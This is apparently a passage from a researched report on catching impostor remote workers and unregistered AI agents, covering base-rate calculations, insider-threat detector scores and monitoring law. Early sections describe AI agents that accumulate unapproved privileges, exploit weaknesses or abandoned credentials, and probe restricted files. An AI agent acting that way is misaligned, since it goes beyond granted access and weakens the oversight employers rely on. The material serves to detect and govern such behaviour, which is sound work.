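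The other signs depend on speed and scale. An account that opens 400 invoices in ten minutes is handling one every 1.5 seconds, much faster than anyone could read them. This is good evidence of software, but the software could be a simple export tool instead of an AI agent. Parallel sessions are more informative when they do different jobs, such as when one edits a spreadsheet on the employee's laptop while another answers customers from a cloud server. The fairest comparison for breadth of access is with colleagues in the same role.

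No published study appears to measure how often honest accounts without agents show these signs. An organisation can collect its own figures by comparing accounts known to run an approved agent with similar accounts that have none. It would then know how many ordinary employees each rule flags before asking anyone to explain their activity. Two signs together are more useful when they are connected, such as when a new grant to an application is followed the next day by a burst of reading through it.

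Some agents will leave no application grant. Those that run on a laptop can use the employee's existing access, so NIST considers them harder to manage centrally. The employer's list of installed software can help find them. Agents that operate a browser are harder to detect. South considers it nearly impossible for a website to tell their actions from the user's, though typing and pointer patterns can reveal some of them. A proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, would let websites recognise agents by a cryptographic signature on their requests, but only if the agents' operators take part.

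When an employee leaves an agent unregistered, the cause is usually more the company's process for requesting tools than dishonesty. Unless the agent has caused harm or there are other grounds for suspicion, the owner can register it, replace the borrowed password with proper credentials and remove any access it does not need. NIST argues that in consumer services the secure option must also be easy, or people will keep sharing their passwords. The same is likely true at work, where the register will stay incomplete if approval takes a month and connecting an agent takes a minute.

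### Which insider indicators still work

Some signs that security teams look for in people also apply to agents, such as unusual data access and steadily growing privileges. IBM, a vendor, claims that agents accumulate privileges nobody explicitly approved. NIST similarly warns that an agent pursuing its goal may exploit a weakness or use abandoned credentials to gain more access. Owners should therefore regularly compare an agent's current permissions with those in the register.

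An agent's past behaviour is a less reliable guide to what is unusual. Cisco Talos points out that an agent may carry out the same task differently each time, so a new pattern may be harmless. It is better to compare the agent's actions with the register, which records what the agent is for. If the expenses agent opens a personnel file, it has gone beyond its task, even if it does so every day.

An agent has no grievances or debts, but its owner may, and might direct the agent to copy files, so the log should record whose authority the agent was using. An agent running at 3am is weak evidence of misuse, since its owner may have scheduled it. Better checks are whether the agent had a current task and whether its owner still works for the company.

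An agent that keeps trying to open restricted files may be trying every route to its goal, or its owner may have forgotten to grant access that the task needs, whereas an employee who does the same may be looking for something to steal. The agent's denied attempts are still worth investigating, because it might next try a route that nobody thought to block. The owner should check what the agent was trying to do before widening its access or stopping it.

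## Combining weak signals and estimating false alarms

No single sign reliably identifies an impostor, so in October 2026 the FBI advised companies to practise "identity in depth", which means layering access controls, detection and repeated identity checks throughout a person's employment. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where an intruder who gets past one barrier should meet another. An impostor may have prepared for any one check but is less likely to have prepared for all of them.

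Layering also lets a company use signs that are too weak to act on alone. According to the FBI, behaviours that look innocent separately can be highly suggestive together, and enough of them can justify "enhanced scrutiny", meaning a closer look at the worker rather than dismissal. The announcement's advice for limiting the false positives that aggressive controls produce is to calibrate checks, review cases properly and adjust as results come in. It gives no error rates, so each employer has to estimate how many honest people its own checks will flag.

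### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has 10,000 remote workers, 10 of whom are impostors. It checks every laptop for unapproved remote desktop software. The check flags 90% of impostors and 2% of honest workers, which is 9 of the 10 impostors and about 200 of the 9,990 honest workers. Its precision, the share of flagged workers who are impostors, is 9 ÷ 209, or 4.3%.

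The check is right about 98% of the workforce, but about 96% of the people it flags are honest because honest workers far outnumber impostors.

The company then checks whether the 209 flagged workers sign in through anonymising VPN services. This check catches 80% of impostors and wrongly flags 5% of honest workers. If the two checks' errors are independent, about 7 impostors and 10 honest workers remain, and precision rises to 42%. The company has cleared 190 honest workers but has also let two more impostors through.

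It could instead investigate anyone whom either check flags. That would catch nearly all 10 impostors, along with about 690 honest workers:

| Rule | Impostors flagged | Honest workers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote desktop check only | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
| Both checks must flag the worker | 7 | 10 | 42% |
| Either check is enough | 10 | 690 | 1.4% |

The order of the checks also affects how many people go through the second one, although the final result is the same. Starting with remote desktop software sends 209 people on to the VPN check, while starting with the VPN check would send about 508 on to the remote desktop check. It usually makes sense to start with a cheap, unintrusive check that rarely flags honest people.

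The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector screening at American nuclear weapons laboratories and similar sites, used the same base rate of 10 spies among 10,000 employees. It assumed a test more accurate than the evidence supported. A sensitive setting would flag 1,606 people, including 8 of the spies, while a strict setting would flag 41 people, including 2 of the spies. The Council concluded that a failed test should lead at most to a detailed investigation, and never directly to action against an employee.

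It also pointed out that doctors can use imperfect screening tests when a more accurate test is available for those who screen positive. The polygraph had no such follow-up. Employers looking for impostors can follow up by asking a flagged worker to come in with identity documents and explain some recent work, although a capable facilitator may still pass.

### When two signs have the same cause

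The 42% figure holds only if the two checks are independent, and many signs of an impostor are not. For example, an honest employee who travels a lot may set off both checks by using remote desktop software to reach an office computer and a VPN to protect the connection in hotels.

Suppose the VPN check flags 40%, instead of 5%, of the 200 honest workers whom the remote desktop check has already flagged. About 80 honest workers then remain alongside the 7 impostors, so precision is only 8%. This is nearly double the precision of the first check alone, whereas an independent check would have raised it almost tenfold.

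The company could easily overlook this, because the VPN check may still flag only 5% of honest workers overall and would look as good as before if the company tested it separately. To find the overlap, the company has to count how many honest workers both checks flag. If each check flags few honest workers but mostly the same ones, the second flag adds little evidence.

Overlap is a particular problem for long checklists. An unusual location, an "impossible travel" alert and a suspicious internet address may all come from one VPN connection, in which case counting them as three signs would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Signs from different parts of a person's employment, such as a remote-control device on the laptop and a job history that a former employer does not recognise, are more likely to be independent. Even these can share a cause, so it is still worth checking them for overlap.

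### The same check on applicants

Precision also depends on whom the company screens. The most widely quoted rate for applicants comes from the detection vendor Pindrop. *Why Your Hiring Process is Now a Cybersecurity Vulnerability* (Shahbuddin, 2025) reported that 1 in 343 applicants for Pindrop's own fully remote jobs had links to North Korea. Brady (2025) brought the figure to a wider audience in the Fortune article *1 in 343 job applicants is now a fake from North Korea*.

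A pool of 10,000 applicants would include about 29 impostors. A check with the same error rates as the remote desktop check would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 199 honest applicants, for a precision of about 12%. That is almost three times the precision for existing workers, because impostors are more common among applicants.

The 1 in 343 rate is weak evidence, however. It covers applicants to one security company, Pindrop, which linked them to North Korea largely through internet addresses, including some that belonged to the VPN service Astrill. Shahbuddin describes two job listings, one with 541 applicants and the other with more than 800. If those were the whole sample, only about four applicants were linked to North Korea. The rate also omits any North Koreans Pindrop failed to notice, and impostors from elsewhere.

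A year later, Halbert (2026), in *Why DPRK IT Workers Change Everything*, put the company's figure much higher, at about 1 in 47, which would raise the check's precision to 49%. But this figure counts applicants with "indicators consistent with potential DPRK connections", which may be a looser standard than before, and Halbert says the figures are not industry-wide measurements. An employer can use both rates to test how much its conclusions depend on the base rate, but neither is a good estimate of the employer's own rate.

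### The same sums with likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios make these calculations shorter. The remote desktop check flags 90% of impostors and 2% of honest workers, so its likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45. The VPN check's ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 if it is independent of the remote desktop check, but falls to 0.80 ÷ 0.40 = 2 if the two checks share a cause.

The calculation starts with the odds that a worker is an impostor before any check. With 10 impostors and 9,990 honest workers, those odds are 1 to 999. Each flag multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

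| Case | Starting odds | Likelihood ratio | Final odds | Chance of being an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, remote desktop flag | 1 to 999 | 45 | 45 to 999 | 4.3% |
| Worker, both flags, independent | 1 to 999 | 45 × 16 = 720 | 720 to 999 | 42% |
| Worker, both flags, shared cause | 1 to 999 | 45 × 2 = 90 | 90 to 999 | 8% |
| Applicant, one flag, base rate 1 in 343 | 1 to 342 | 45 | 45 to 342 | 12% |
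| Applicant, one flag, base rate 1 in 47 | 1 to 46 | 45 | 45 to 46 | 49% |

The probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of both numbers. For example, odds of 45 to 999 give a probability of 45 ÷ (45 + 999), or 4.3%.

This layout keeps the strength of the evidence separate from the base rate. An investigator who thinks impostors are rarer than 1 in 1,000 can change the starting odds without changing anything else. If the company had only 2 impostors instead of 10, a worker with a remote desktop flag would have about a 0.9% chance of being an impostor.

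### How detection software scores on test data

Companies can also buy or build software that looks for insiders in activity logs. Most published tests of such software use the CERT datasets from Carnegie Mellon University, which contain the logins, emails, file use, web visits and USB activity of invented employees. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) reports that version 4.2 has 1,000 users, 70 of them malicious, and version 5.2 has about 2,000, 99 of them malicious. Insiders therefore make up 5% to 7% of the users, at least 50 times the share in the worked example.

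Researchers often make insiders even more common in the test itself. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RedChronos*, limited the number of innocent samples to below 20,000, following earlier studies. Their scores imply that nearly a quarter of the samples they tested on version 4.2 were malicious. The last column below recalculates precision for four of the systems they compared, assuming that the error rates stayed the same but only 1 sample in 1,000 was malicious:

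| System | Malicious samples caught | Innocent samples wrongly flagged | Published precision | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedChronos | 98.7% | 2.2% | 93.3% | 4.3% |
| Audit-LLM | 95.8% | 3.7% | 94.3% | 2.5% |
| LogGPT | 91.4% | 18.4% | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| DeepLog | 71.5% | 33.5% | 68.4% | 0.2% |

RedChronos has almost the same likelihood ratio as the hypothetical remote desktop check, so it has the same precision. A buyer who saw only the published 93.3% would expect a very different workload.

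Accuracy is even less informative when insiders are rare. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used 385 artificial log entries, four of which were threats. Software that never flagged anything would have been 99% accurate. Both language models tested caught all four threats, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 raised 45 false alarms in a control run with no threats. Beadles and Cain recommend judging detectors by precision and recall (the share of insiders caught), because measures based on the false positive rate can hide how many false alarms a detector raises when threats are rare.

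A detector's score also depends on whether it is judged by day or by user. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high. One standard method scored 0.021 when judged on each day of each user's activity and 0.450 when judged on each user. Judging by user helps the score because an insider needs to look suspicious on only one day to be caught. But false alarms also add up over time, as they do when an employer runs an AI-text detector on many documents. A detector that wrongly flags 2.2% of working days at random will flag 36% of honest workers at least once in 20 days.

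### Why the scores do not transfer

According to Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues in *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a detector trained on one company's users rarely works directly at another because it learns what is normal at the first, and jobs, habits and rules differ between companies. In *Chimera* (2025), one detector's F1 score fell by 49.1% when the researchers moved it from CERT data to a simulated finance firm.

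The simulated employees in the CERT data also behave too predictably. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Facade* that this makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in a large company, where people often do unusual things for good reasons. The malicious employees are also a poor match for impostors. They leak data, steal intellectual property or sabotage systems, and no one in the dataset was hired under a false name and quietly does the job.

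Some researchers also tune a detector on the data they use to test it. Li and colleagues refined their prompt on 4,000 log entries from CERT version 4.2 and weighted their language models by performance on the test set. On each dataset, the whole system had the same scores as the best single model. The National Research Council warned against this in 2003 and advised testing any rule on new data.

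Language models avoid the need to train a detector on past attacks, but their false alarm rates vary widely. Li and colleagues used the same prompt on CERT version 4.2 and found that DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged 2.2% of innocent samples and Llama 3.3 flagged 64.4%, although both caught about 99% of the malicious ones. Another model wrongly flagged 16.3% of innocent samples on version 4.2 but only 1.9% on version 5.2. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that did well in one test will do well on its own logs.

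*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) found a similar spread on a newer simulated company with three insiders. Some models reached equally good final verdicts but differed about a hundredfold in how many innocent records they flagged along the way. In one scenario, an attacker tricked an employee by phone and then used the employee's account. The weaker models noticed the attack but blamed the employee.

Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, tried to reduce false alarms by dividing detection between two language models. One scores short stretches of activity on 17 risks, such as unusual file access, and the other looks for suspicious runs of high scores. On CERT version 5.2, the best arrangement raised F1 by 11.4 percentage points over an earlier system that caught every threat but had low precision. However, 46% of the test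 samples were malicious, and the innocent ones all came from the malicious users' quieter periods, so the test doesn't show how many ordinary colleagues the system would flag.

Many of these studies used small or older models. Current models may well make fewer mistakes, but they would need to make far fewer to reach 50% precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. To reach that precision, even a detector that caught every impostor could wrongly flag no more than about 0.1% of honest workers.

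### Evaluations inside real companies

The most informative field test comes from Google, which has used a system called Facade since 2018. Facade scores each access to a document, database table or internal web service. The score is high if the access is unusual for someone with that person's role, team and colleagues. Kantchelian and colleagues asked 15 employees to act as insiders by looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for an unreleased product. They gave the volunteers goals but let them choose their own methods.

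Each day the researchers ranked everyone at the company by how suspicious their past week looked, leaving out people examined in the previous seven days. By examining the top 10 each day, they would have found three or four of the 15 volunteers. That is impressive among more than 100,000 employees, but at least 11 volunteers would have been missed. The real result could be worse, because the researchers assumed that an analyst would always recognise an insider they examined.

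Facade would probably do less well against impostors who only want a salary. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect misuse that looks like the person's everyday work. It also doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents, because it learns what is normal from meetings, code reviews and reporting lines.

Li and colleagues tested RedChronos at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, and estimated that it cut the number of logs staff had to review by about 90%. They do not report how many real threats were among the logs that staff no longer read. No published field evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how well any system finds impostor workers.

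### Setting a threshold

A threshold is the amount of evidence that leads to a particular action. It should depend on how common impostors are and on the harm from each kind of mistake. The National Research Council gives a standard rule from statistics, which in this setting says to act when:

likelihood ratio > (honest workers ÷ impostors) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed impostor)

In the worked example there are 999 honest workers for every impostor. Suppose the company considers missing an impostor 100 times as bad as reviewing an honest worker's records. The likelihood ratio needed to justify a review is then 999 ÷ 100, or about 10, and the remote desktop flag's ratio of 45 is well above that. Suspension harms an honest worker much more than a review does. If the company considers a wrongful suspension as bad as a missed impostor, the threshold for suspension is 999, and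 even two independent flags, with a combined ratio of 720, don't justify it.

The company needs a separate threshold for each action. The costs and the base rate will be rough estimates, so it should repeat the calculation with higher and lower values. If a small change reverses the decision, it should collect more evidence.

Staff time also limits how many alerts a company can review. If each review takes three hours, the remote desktop check would create about 630 hours of work. A company with less time can rank workers by the strength of the evidence and review as many as it can handle properly, as Google does. Even a low error rate can produce too many alerts when the check runs on every action instead of every person. Kantchelian and colleagues calculate that a 0.1% false positive rate on 10 million daily events would produce 10,000 alerts a day.

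A rule that always requires two signs is simple but can be too rigid. Flynt found that such a rule could never catch a careless employee whose only sign was a password left in shared code. An especially strong sign, such as the same damaged identity card in two workers' files, should be enough on its own to start a review.

Until a company has more data, using a handful of well-understood signs, with a written reason for the weight of each, is safer than combining dozens of signs into one automatic score. Ten yes-or-no signs already have 1,024 possible combinations, and few employers have confirmed even 10 impostors. A score built from so few cases would mostly reflect the habits of those particular people.

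### Testing the programme with planted cases

An employer can run harmless tests to estimate how many impostors its checks catch. A volunteer could attach a remote-control device to a spare company laptop, sign in through an unfamiliar VPN, or run an unregistered agent on a test account with no real data. The employer should record whether an alert appears, how quickly, and whether it reaches someone who can act on it. Volunteers need written permission, and a senior manager who knows about the test should be able to stop it before anyone calls the police or cuts off a real employee's access. The tests should never use a real outsider's identity.

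Small tests measure the catch rate imprecisely. If a programme finds 4 of 15 planted cases, its measured catch rate is 27%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 55%. The result also applies only to the methods that the testers thought of. Repeating the exercise with new volunteers who choose their own approach, as Google's volunteers did, gives a better idea of how the programme handles unexpected methods.

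The company can estimate its false positive rate, which planted cases do not measure, by running its checks on remote workers whose identity and work it has already confirmed thoroughly. If the checks flag 10 of 500 such workers, the rate is about 2%. The company can also use this group to measure how often two checks flag the same honest person.

The company should also record the outcome of every real flag, including any innocent explanation. Reviewers should not know at first how strong the original alert was or whether the case was planted. The National Research Council found that studies of polygraph tests were biased when examiners already knew the other evidence. A reviewer who expects to find an impostor may likewise read too much into an ordinary record.

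### Checking workers nobody flagged

Investigators who check only flagged workers never learn whom they missed. One remedy is to give some randomly chosen unflagged workers the same identity check. Announcing this in advance as a routine audit is fairer, because being selected then does not imply suspicion.

Pindrop did something similar with applicants. Shahbuddin reports that in one round of hiring, staff flagged 101 of 541 CVs as potentially fraudulent. They then moved many of the other 440 applicants forward and found three more with apparent links to North Korea. One had a convincing work history and a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity, but used a face swap in a live interview. CV screening alone would have missed all three. The company does not say how many of the 101 were impostors, so the precision of its screening is unknown.

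Random checks are less informative among existing employees, where impostors are rarer. If a company examines 300 unflagged workers and finds no impostors, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people examined. In the worked example, 9,791 workers are unflagged after the remote desktop check, so up to 98 of them could still be impostors. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company would have to examine about 3,000 workers and find no impostors.

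A sample of 300 can therefore reveal a badly failing programme but cannot measure a small number of misses. The company can learn more from the same effort by taking larger samples from groups where impostors are more likely or could do more damage, such as recently hired remote developers with access to source code. To estimate a rate for the whole workforce, it then has to weight each group's results by the group's size.

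## Limiting the privacy and discrimination costs of monitoring

Nearly everyone a detection programme examines is honest, so honest workers bear most of the harm it causes. That harm is small if the employer only reads the names of devices plugged into a laptop, and large if the employer records everything on the screen.

### What honest workers lose

Screen recording is among the most intrusive methods. A recording meant to reveal remote control of a computer may also capture a message from a partner, a medical appointment or a bank balance. The people who wrote to the worker never agreed to the recording and usually don't know about it. In December 2024 the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for constantly filming staff and for using software that measured their inactivity and took regular screenshots. Recordings are also a security risk, because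 anyone who breaks into the archive may find passwords and customer records.

The risk of collecting location data depends on how precise it is. An approximate location is enough to check whether a laptop is in the right country. Exact tracking can reveal where someone sleeps, worships or sees a doctor, and could endanger a worker hiding from a violent former partner.

Stolen biometric data, such as a face scan or fingerprint, is hard to replace because people cannot change their faces the way they change a password.

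Monitoring burdens workers even when nobody misuses the data. Staff in Amazon's French warehouses carried scanners that logged each task and pause. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) concludes that this put workers under continuous pressure and could require them to justify even a short interruption. A camera that stays on also shows a remote worker's home and family.

### Effects on stress, trust and performance

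The best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 233 results from 70 separate samples of people. They report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one:

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
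|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 16 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 34 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 32 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or breaking rules | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 11 |

These effects are small. Suppose an employer monitored half its staff, and half of all staff counted as highly stressed. A correlation of 0.11 would mean about 56% of the monitored workers were highly stressed, compared with 44% of the others. The correlation with stress was 0.16 in real workplaces and zero in laboratories, where people may do a dull task for only a few minutes. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect matters when people experience it for hours a day over many years.

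The average effect of monitoring on performance in the meta-analysis was almost exactly zero, although *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) lists higher productivity, better planning and safer work among monitoring's possible benefits. An employer should therefore not count on a productivity gain to offset the cost of a security programme.

Counterproductive behaviour was slightly more common where employers monitored more. Monitoring may provoke it, perhaps because workers take monitoring as a sign of distrust, but employers may also monitor more where staff already misbehave. Most of the workplace studies cannot separate these explanations because they only measured monitoring and behaviour together. Results also varied widely between studies. For counterproductive behaviour, the reported spread implies true correlations with monitoring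 from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so monitoring may reduce misconduct in some workplaces.

How the employer uses the data seems to matter. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback on their performance and −0.02 when it did not. For job satisfaction, the correlations were −0.31 and −0.10. Performance targets were also associated with lower satisfaction, though only two samples had them. These comparisons suggest that a security programme will do less harm if managers cannot use its records to judge how hard people work.

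There is less evidence on trust, which Siegel and colleagues did not analyse separately. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more open and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance.

All this research is an imperfect guide to impostor detection. Half the studies in Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and much of the workplace research was done in call centres, where employers already measured the work closely. A quiet check of device names probably causes less stress than a call centre's timers, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

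### The cases for and against wider monitoring

The main security argument for monitoring after hiring is that hiring checks cannot detect a facilitator who later hands over the laptop. *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud*, a briefing by Fisch, Junck and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, therefore advises employers to analyse login patterns, audit payroll, tie each laptop to a verified person and restrict access by location. It also suggests employment contracts that let the employer audit how staff use company systems.

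Fisch and colleagues warn that a company whose weak controls let in North Korean workers could face criminal liability, but they report that neither the US Justice Department nor the Treasury's sanctions office has brought a case against a company that hired one unknowingly. The legal risk is real but untested, so an employer should not use it to justify unlimited surveillance.

A better argument for monitoring is that it can protect other people's privacy. An impostor in a hospital's IT department may be able to read patients' records, and one in payroll may see colleagues' bank details. An employer that refuses to check its own systems spares its staff from being monitored but leaves this information less protected from impostors.

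Worker-rights advocates can reply that monitored workers have little power to refuse. An employee who needs the salary will sign almost any audit clause. Managers may also find new uses for the data, such as using logs collected to catch impostors to review performance or identify union organisers. A programme that watches everyone closely will intrude on thousands of people to find a handful of impostors.

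The two sides disagree mainly about how many more impostors an employer would catch by watching people closely than by checking a few technical records. No published study appears to have measured this. In the Huntress cases, investigators opened browser histories and stored files only after less intrusive evidence had given them grounds for suspicion. This supports routine technical checks for everyone in a sensitive role, but gives little support for recording everyone's screens or messages in advance. An employer that wants to go further should have to show what the extra monitoring would find.

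### Privacy law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already places that burden on the employer. Most employers rely on its "legitimate interests" basis to justify security monitoring, and keeping out impostors easily qualifies. The monitoring must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work reasonably well, and workers' rights must not outweigh the employer's interest. Consent is seldom a valid basis because workers often can't refuse freely, so the audit clause that Fisch and colleagues suggest would not be enough by itself.

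Under the GDPR, employers must complete a data protection impact assessment before they start any monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to workers. The assessment describes the data and its purpose, explains why the monitoring is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, the employer must consult the regulator. The GDPR also restricts letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect someone, such as a rejection or dismissal. In Germany, the works council usually has to agree to technical monitoring as well.

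The leading human rights case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu's employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. It then recorded his messages for about a week in 2007, including intimate ones to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of company resources. He knew the company banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had told him in advance that it might read his messages. The Court found that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life. It set out questions for national courts to ask:

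- Did the employer tell the worker in advance that it might monitor communications, and how?
- How much did it monitor, for how long, and who saw the results?
- Did it have a legitimate reason, especially for reading the content of messages?
- Could a less intrusive method have achieved the same aim?
- What happened to the worker as a result?
- What safeguards did the worker have?

An employer can use the same list to review a detection programme. Most sign-in and hardware checks should do well on it if staff know about them. Reading everyone's chat messages in case someone is an impostor would probably fail the third and fourth questions.

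The Amazon warehouse case shows how courts apply these ideas to automatic measurements. In December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million, partly over three indicators. One flagged items that a worker scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart, and the other two measured pauses. On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled the indicators lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's digest of European court decisions, *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026).

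The narrow scope of the indicators persuaded the court. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the rapid-scan alert applied to only one kind of task and was meant to catch storage errors, not to set a pace. The idle-time alert appeared only after more than ten minutes without a scan. The third indicator covered short periods around scheduled breaks.

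But the court agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had no good reason to keep every indicator for 31 days. The CNIL had suggested that live data and weekly totals would be enough to plan work and train staff. Amazon did not contest several other breaches, including its failure to inform temporary workers properly.

The ruling creates a practical problem for employers looking for impostors, because they often need old records. Huntress examined six months of sign-in logs in its healthcare investigation, and a company that deleted everything after a month would have lost most of that evidence. The court faulted Amazon for failing to show why it needed each indicator for so long, but it did not set a general limit of 31 days. An employer can therefore set a separate retention period for each type of record, with a written reason. It might keep sign-in logs for six months, for security investigations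 only, and delete a routine hardware scan as soon as it has been checked and found to show nothing suspicious.

The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. Under the guidance, employers should be open about monitoring, choose the least intrusive method, and monitor in secret only in exceptional circumstances. They should also expect people to have more privacy at home than in an office. The guidance lists keystroke monitoring and biometric data among the cases that need an impact assessment. Parliament has since amended the underlying law, so employers should check for updates.

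The regulator has enforced these principles. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers. The company had not shown why identity cards or key fobs would not be enough, and staff had no clear way to opt out. Detecting impostors is a better reason for a biometric check than timekeeping, but an employer should still offer an alternative, such as showing documents in person.

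### The EU AI Act

Employers in the EU who use AI for these checks must also comply with the AI Act, which since 2 February 2025 has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as the face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would cover a tool that scores how nervous a candidate sounds, but not one that only compares a candidate's face with a passport photograph. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe serious doubts about the science of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. In the United States, a federal law on lie detectors bars most private employers from using voice stress analysers.

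The Act also classes much of the AI used in hiring and managing workers as "high-risk", so employers may use it only under certain conditions. One example in the Commission's draft is a system that checks applicants' backgrounds and rates each applicant as low, medium or high risk. The system would count as high-risk AI even if a person formally reviewed each result, because the rating heavily influences who advances. AI checks on provisionally hired workers can also count if a worker who fails them could lose the job.

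*EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that the same category covers AI that monitors workers' behaviour or affects dismissal. Some systems that do only a minor task are exempt, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says this exemption does not cover systems that profile people, for instance by scoring their reliability or behaviour. Software that gives each employee an insider-risk score is therefore very likely to be high-risk. A simple search for a list of device names may not count as AI.

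The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk employment rules. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026. The delay does not affect the emotion-recognition ban or the GDPR. Once the rules take effect, employers will have to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems, tell workers and their representatives before using them, and keep the systems' logs for at least six months. The Commission expected to finish its guidelines by the end of 2026.

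### State and city rules in the United States

American federal law gives employers wide freedom to monitor their own systems, especially if staff have consented. Many of the specific limits come from states and cities. Hillstead, in *Weighing In on Electronic Performance Monitoring*, names Connecticut, Delaware and New York as states that require employers to disclose electronic monitoring. The rules in New York, Illinois and California affect impostor checks in different ways:

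| Place | Main rules | What they mean for impostor checks |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Employers that monitor email, phone or internet use must give new staff written notice, get their acknowledgement and display a notice | Sign-in and network monitoring should appear in the notice |
| New York City | Employers need a recent independent bias audit and must notify candidates before using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion | A fraud score that decides which candidates advance may be covered |
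| Illinois | Companies need written consent before they collect face geometry, voiceprints or fingerprints, and people can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation | Face matching and many liveness checks need a consent form and a deletion schedule |
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers must disclose certain uses of AI in employment decisions and may not use AI in ways that discriminate | Employers should test AI screening tools for unequal results |
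| California | Workers and applicants can ask larger businesses for their personal data, and rules finalised in 2025 require notices and other rights for automated employment decisions from January 2027 | Software that rejects or suspends people with little human involvement needs particular care |

The Illinois biometric law has been expensive for employers because it allows workers to sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one award when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric in the same way. Without that limit, daily face checks could have multiplied the damages. Illinois also requires employers to get an applicant's consent before using AI to analyse a video interview.

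California defines automated decisions by whether software replaces, or largely replaces, human judgement. A system may therefore fall outside the rules if a reviewer understands its alerts and has the authority to reject them, but not if the reviewer approves every alert without looking. Separate civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply California's discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the related records for four years.

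Remote hiring makes these rules harder to follow, since one job advertisement can attract applicants from every state. A company may find it simpler to give everyone written notice and ask for their biometric consent than to keep separate procedures for each state.

### Who falls under suspicion

A monitoring programme can comply with every privacy rule and still discriminate. Publicity about North Korean workers makes it easy to suspect anyone who looks East Asian, speaks with an accent or has recently migrated, but these traits are poor signs of an impostor. Suppose a company has 1,000 honest employees of East Asian origin and 10 impostors. Even if all 10 impostors appeared East Asian, they would make up only about 1% of the employees who did. In practice, many impostors would not appear East Asian, because they hire facilitators and freelancers.

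Screening by name, which the FBI warns against, can harm victims of identity theft a second time. They may already have a tax bill for wages somebody else earned and an employment record listing jobs they never held. An ordinary background check could then make them look dishonest. If an outside agency runs the check, American law generally requires the employer to give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. An employer that screens against its own list should offer a similar chance to correct mistakes.

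Neutral-looking signs can also affect some groups more than others:

| Sign | Honest people it is likely to catch | A fairer check |
|---|---|---|
| A name linked to an earlier case | Identity-theft victims, people with common names | Compare document images, phone numbers and delivery addresses |
| An accent or translation software | People who work in a second language | Ask about the work, and allow extra time or written answers |
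| Different names on different documents | Married or transgender people, people whose names have several spellings in English | Ask everyone for previous names and accept an explanation |
| VPN use or sign-ins from abroad | Migrants visiting family, people used to internet censorship | Let staff register travel in advance, and look at which device approved the login |
| Reluctance to appear on camera | Some disabled or religious people, people in shared homes | Offer an in-person check or a private room |

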